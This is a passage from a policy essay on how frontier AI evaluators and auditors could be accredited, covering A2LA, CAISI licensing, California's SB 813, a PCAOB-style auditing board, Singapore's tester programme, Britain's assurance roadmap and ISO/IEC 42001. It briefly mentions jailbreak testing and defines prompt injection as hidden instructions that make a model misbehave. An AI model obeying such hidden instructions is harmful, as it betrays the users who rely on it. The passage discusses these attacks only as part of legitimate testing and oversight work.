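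A2LA already accredits laboratories and certifiers for Energy Star. It also has programmes for laboratories that test for threat agents and for firms that assess cloud services under FedRAMP, so it has experience with sensitive work. It lists no programme for AI evaluation.

Accreditation bodies charge the organisations they assess, so they have the same kind of conflict of interest as the evaluators. The conflict is weaker for them, because A2LA works in dozens of fields and losing one AI evaluator would barely affect its income. But it competes with other American accreditation bodies, and an evaluator that found it too strict could apply elsewhere. The scheme owner would need to set the same conditions for all of them, as the EPA does, and require them to tell each other which evaluators they have refused. Britain has less of this problem because UKAS is its only national accreditation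 body.

CAISI has staff who know how to test frontier models, but it has no power to license anyone. The June House draft would have given it that power, along with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). That is nearly seven times the $15 million budget that Sexton reports. The money would also have had to pay for writing standards, studying security risks and monitoring foreign competitors, but licensing a dozen evaluators should take only a small part of it.

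CAISI's independence would be harder to secure than its funding. Under the draft, the Commerce secretary would have appointed CAISI's director. CAISI also runs its own tests, so it would license organisations whose results might contradict its own. Congress would probably have to put CAISI's testing and licensing in separate offices for it to meet ISO/IEC 17011's independence rule.

California has gone further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading applications and cybersecurity lapses. IVOs may charge the developers they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. A companion law creates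 a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have set up a specialist commission to write the standards. The final law gives the work to a general administrative agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups could provide the necessary knowledge, but the agency will need its own technical staff to notice when the engineers suggest criteria that favor their employers. A weak standard would do limited harm at first, because no developer has to hire an IVO and courts may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

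### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would prefer a new non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An accreditation body mainly assesses whether an organisation can do good work, while the PCAOB also checks firms' completed audits for mistakes.

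The AI board would write standards for auditors, subject to a government's final approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a non-profit, it could pay more than government does, which would help it compete with developers for staff.

The board could inspect an auditor by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work. This would reveal far more than reading the first auditor's written procedures, but it could be expensive. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Repeating ten investigations of that size would cost $4 million in computing, plus salaries. If the board also accepted free credits, it would depend on the developers as METR does.

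Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the board's members so that no single government controls it. They also want the board to have several sources of funding and many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. These are good safeguards, but a board with enforcement powers would need new laws in the main countries involved.

In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of audit quality. One proposed measure is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Such reviews need no legislation and would be valuable to any future accreditation body. If good auditors often disagreed, the body would know it did not yet have a common standard to enforce.

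### Singapore's tester programme

On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme specifically for accrediting AI testers, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, will run it. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains that businesses struggle to find capable testers because nobody has clearly defined what makes a tester qualified.

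Companies can apply for accreditation if they offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, rather than just selling a testing tool. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says assessors will compare each testing service with guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They will also check the company's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it does the kinds of work it advertises. Applicants pay nothing. Accreditation lasts 12 months, so the foundation can raise its requirements every year.

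The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. In July it was still discussing the scope with industry and collecting expressions of interest, and it is unclear whether the programme has since opened.

Singapore's programme for certifying AI testing firms is unlikely to help much with frontier evaluation in its present form. It covers applications, such as a hospital's chatbot, and its published criteria don't mention tests of whether a model could help to build a weapon. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that tested 30 applications from 14 sectors for risks such as prompt injection, where hidden instructions make a model misbehave. Applicants must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which could exclude foreign specialists.

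The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. That should attract applicants to a new scheme, but the foundation's two roles can conflict, because it would be embarrassed to withdraw accreditation from a firm it had recommended.

### Why Britain put people first

The UK considered accrediting AI assurance firms and decided to wait. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of firms that check AI systems:

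- **Professional certification or registration** would show that individuals have the right skills. The department thought this had the most potential in the near term, although it considered an immediate regulated profession premature.
- **Certification of methods** would approve a particular process, such as an audit for bias. The department worried that this would imply a consensus on good methods that did not exist. It also cited Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes an average of six months to a year.
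- **Accreditation of firms** would show that an organisation is competent and impartial. The department found too few standards to base this on, and the firms' services were too varied for one set of requirements.

Registering individuals first makes sense for a market of 524 companies doing very different work. It fits frontier evaluation less well, because a certified expert still can't run a dangerous-capability test without secure premises and access to the model. But it could help produce the assessors that accreditation bodies lack.

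Progress has been slow. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs, and map the information assurance firms need from clients. A professional certificate would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

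### UKAS and ISO/IEC 42001

One complete accreditation chain already covers frontier developers' management systems, though not their models. The American accreditation body ANAB accredits Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, and Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, according to Anthropic (2025).

UKAS took longer. During its pilot, it set up a technical committee, hired AI specialists under contract, and watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applications in progress. The British certifier BSI received the first accreditation, announced on 17 November (BSI, 2025), nearly two years after the standard came out. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* confirms that the pilot is over and applications remain open.

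The pilot suggests that an existing accreditation body can hire the AI expertise it lacks. But UKAS was working with a fixed standard and a familiar kind of audit. If UKAS took two years to prepare for a new hacking test, the best models could probably solve every task in the test before it accredited the first laboratory.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An auditor might check that a developer assesses the risks of each new model, makes somebody responsible for them and keeps records. The auditor doesn't have to find out whether the model can break into a corporate network. Two developers could therefore hold identical certificates even if only one of their models had that ability.

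Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development as well as products. But the audits do not test whether staff understand what they are building. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which examines AI that controls physical systems such as robotaxis, warns that the standard does not certify that a system is safe or secure.

Anthropic has held its certificate since January 2025 and still left its biological filters off for eleven months in conversations with contractors. A good management auditor might have asked who was responsible for checking that the filters were on. But certificates typically last three years, with one surveillance audit a year, so a lapse like this could easily begin and end between audits.

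### Surviving a change of government

Governments often change their AI institutions. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department rebranded it in 2025, according to Nextgov. The British government's website now labels the assurance roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and its successor may have different priorities.

Energy Star's move to the Energy Department shows the advantage of keeping accreditation outside the agency that owns the scheme. A laboratory that A2LA has accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 remains accredited when the scheme moves to another agency, although the new owner may have to recognise it again. An evaluator whose only credential was a CAISI licence could be left with no credential if CAISI closed. A licensing law could reduce this risk by naming a successor to CAISI and keeping existing licences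 valid during a transfer.

However, an accreditation body can't keep the specification up to date. If the scheme owner stopped updating it, accredited laboratories could keep running an obsolete test correctly. Each frontier specification should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, unless the owner renews it. Once it expired, certifiers would have to stop issuing certificates, which would be inconvenient but much safer than issuing misleading ones.

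Writing the scheme into law protects it only partly. A future governor of California couldn't abolish the duties in SB 813 by order, but the law provides no money for them, so the agency could continue to exist while doing very little. A levy on developers, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose for paying evaluators, would be harder to cut off than an annual budget.

### Recognition across borders

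Ordinary accreditation crosses borders fairly easily. Amazon's cloud business also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* says the certificate is valid in every country with a member of the International Accreditation Forum, whose work Global ACI has since taken over. Even so, BSI obtained accreditation for the same standard from British, Dutch and American bodies, the last in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). BSI may have found that customers prefer an accreditation body they know, even when a foreign one is formally equivalent.

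Mutual recognition depends on letting foreign assessors inspect the work. UKAS could watch certifiers in China because those certifiers were auditing management systems. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's assessors watch a laboratory use classified intelligence to test whether a model could help make a weapon. Under Trump's June order, even the American test of models' hacking abilities is classified, so most foreign laboratories could not read the method, let alone gain accreditation for it.

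Common Criteria offers a partial solution. Its members generally accept one another's certificates only at the lower assurance levels, and make their own arrangements for more demanding evaluations. Countries could similarly recognise one another's accreditations of frontier AI evaluators for record-keeping, information security and unclassified tests, while each kept its classified tests to itself. Close allies could share more, as the British and American institutes did when they assessed Kimi K3 together.

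Allies could also agree to warn each other when a model failed a classified test, naming the type of danger without revealing the test questions. The government that received the warning could then run its own test or restrict the model as a precaution. A pass would be much harder to accept, because that government would have to trust a test it had never seen.
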